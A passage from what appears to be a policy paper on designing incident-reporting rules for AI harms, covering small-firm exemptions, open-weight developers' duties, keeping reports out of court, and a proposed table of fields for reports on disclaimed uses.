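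Exempting companies with few employees would be a mistake. American workplace law excuses most businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury records, which makes sense because they have few workers who could be injured. But a five-person recruitment firm using AI could reject 50,000 applicants a year. A threshold based on the number of people affected would work better. Very small deployers could file a short first report and leave the technical questions to the developer.

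Developers of open-weight models could not meet a duty to monitor use. A lighter duty could require them to publish a contact address, forward complaints to the company that runs the app if they can identify it, and warn users of the model about faults they have confirmed. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that host models for download, or run them for others, publish periodic reports on how much people use the models. These reports would help regulators estimate how often a use leads to harm, though they would not reveal individual harms.

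### Reports as evidence in court

A clause stating that a report is not an admission of fault does little to reduce the fear of lawsuits that McGregor blames for companies' silence, because the injured person's lawyers may still use the report to find evidence.

Gailmard and colleagues compare 11 reporting systems and list four as shielding at least some reporters from civil liability. These protections mostly cover people who report voluntarily, such as doctors, and only the vaccine system also protects manufacturers. They are a weak precedent for protecting a company that has a legal duty to report harm it caused.

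American law bars the official investigator's reports on air accidents from lawsuits for damages but leaves other evidence available. An AI law could similarly keep a company's report out of court while leaving the conversation, the model's settings and the company's ordinary records open to the victim. The protection would have to cover only what the company wrote for the report, because otherwise a company could attach damaging documents to its report and claim that they were barred from court too.

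This would have preserved the most important evidence in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the conversations that the family quoted in its complaint. It would not satisfy a company that is more worried about disclosing the conversations than about disclosing its own analysis of them.

### What a report on a disclaimed use should contain

Whichever design legislators choose, the current forms would miss much of the important information, because none of the main databases has a field for a disclaimer. The following fields would capture it.

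| Field | What to record | Who can usually supply it |
|---|---|---|
| **Terms** | The exact wording, where it appeared (policy, contract, licence or model card), its date, and whether it was a ban, a condition or a warning | Developer, or anyone with a saved copy |
| **Notice** | What the user saw on screen, and when | User; whoever runs the app |
| **Response** | Whether the system refused, warned or simply answered | User; whoever has the logs |
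| **Monitoring** | Whether an automatic check flagged the exchange, whether a person reviewed it, and what they did | Whoever runs the checks |
| **System** | App, model, version, settings and any further training | Developer and deployer |
| **Roles** | Who used the system, who provided it and who supplied the model, and whether the use was private | Any reporter, with "unknown" allowed |
| **Outcome** | What happened, how serious it was, and how the reporter knows | User, family, hospital or deployer |
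| **Causal link** | What decision followed the answer, and what the person would probably have done otherwise | User or deployer |
| **Scale** | How many similar exchanges there were, and how many people used the system this way | Developer or app company |
| **Interests** | Who investigated, and what they stand to lose | Everyone who contributes |

Reports are most useful when they include both the developer's terms and the chatbot's response. Suppose a regulator has 200 reports of harm from medical questions that a developer's terms warn against. The chatbot answered without any warning in 150 of them, warned the user in 30, and refused until the user rephrased the question in 20. In the 150 cases without a warning, the disclaimer appeared only in terms that the user had probably not read, and the developer could fix that by changing the product. The 20 refusals would need a different remedy,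 but a database that recorded only "misuse" would not distinguish them from the rest.

The monitoring field shows whether the developer had a chance to act. The developer needs more reviewers if its software flagged a conversation that nobody looked at, and better software if it flagged nothing. Because the developer has a reason to describe its monitoring generously, a regulator should be able to check this answer against the logs. Matias and Zhang want strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest in incident reports, and the last field in the table is a simple version of that.

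Reports could record each party's role using the method in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents. The study codes who deployed the system, who provided it and who supplied the component that failed, and records each party as named, described or unknown. It has a separate code for private use. A user of the counselling app in Case C could name the app company and mark the model's supplier as unknown, and an investigator could fill in the supplier later.

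The European Commission's draft form asks when an incident started, when it ended and when someone detected it, but does not define these events, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. The patient in Case A might have asked the chatbot on 2 March, entered hospital on 4 March and suspected the chatbot only on 20 April. A form should ask for all three dates and let the reporter mark each as known, estimated or unknown. The first date identifies the model version and the terms in force, and the gap between the second and the third shows how long it took someone to connect the harm to the AI.

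No private user could complete the whole table, and few would submit a form that required it. The first report from a user needs only four answers: what they asked, what the system replied, what happened next, and whether the investigator may see the conversation. The companies can add the rest within a fixed period. A deployer should have to supply more at the start, including the system it used and the decision it made. In Case B it should also supply each group's rejection rate, because no one else can calculate it.
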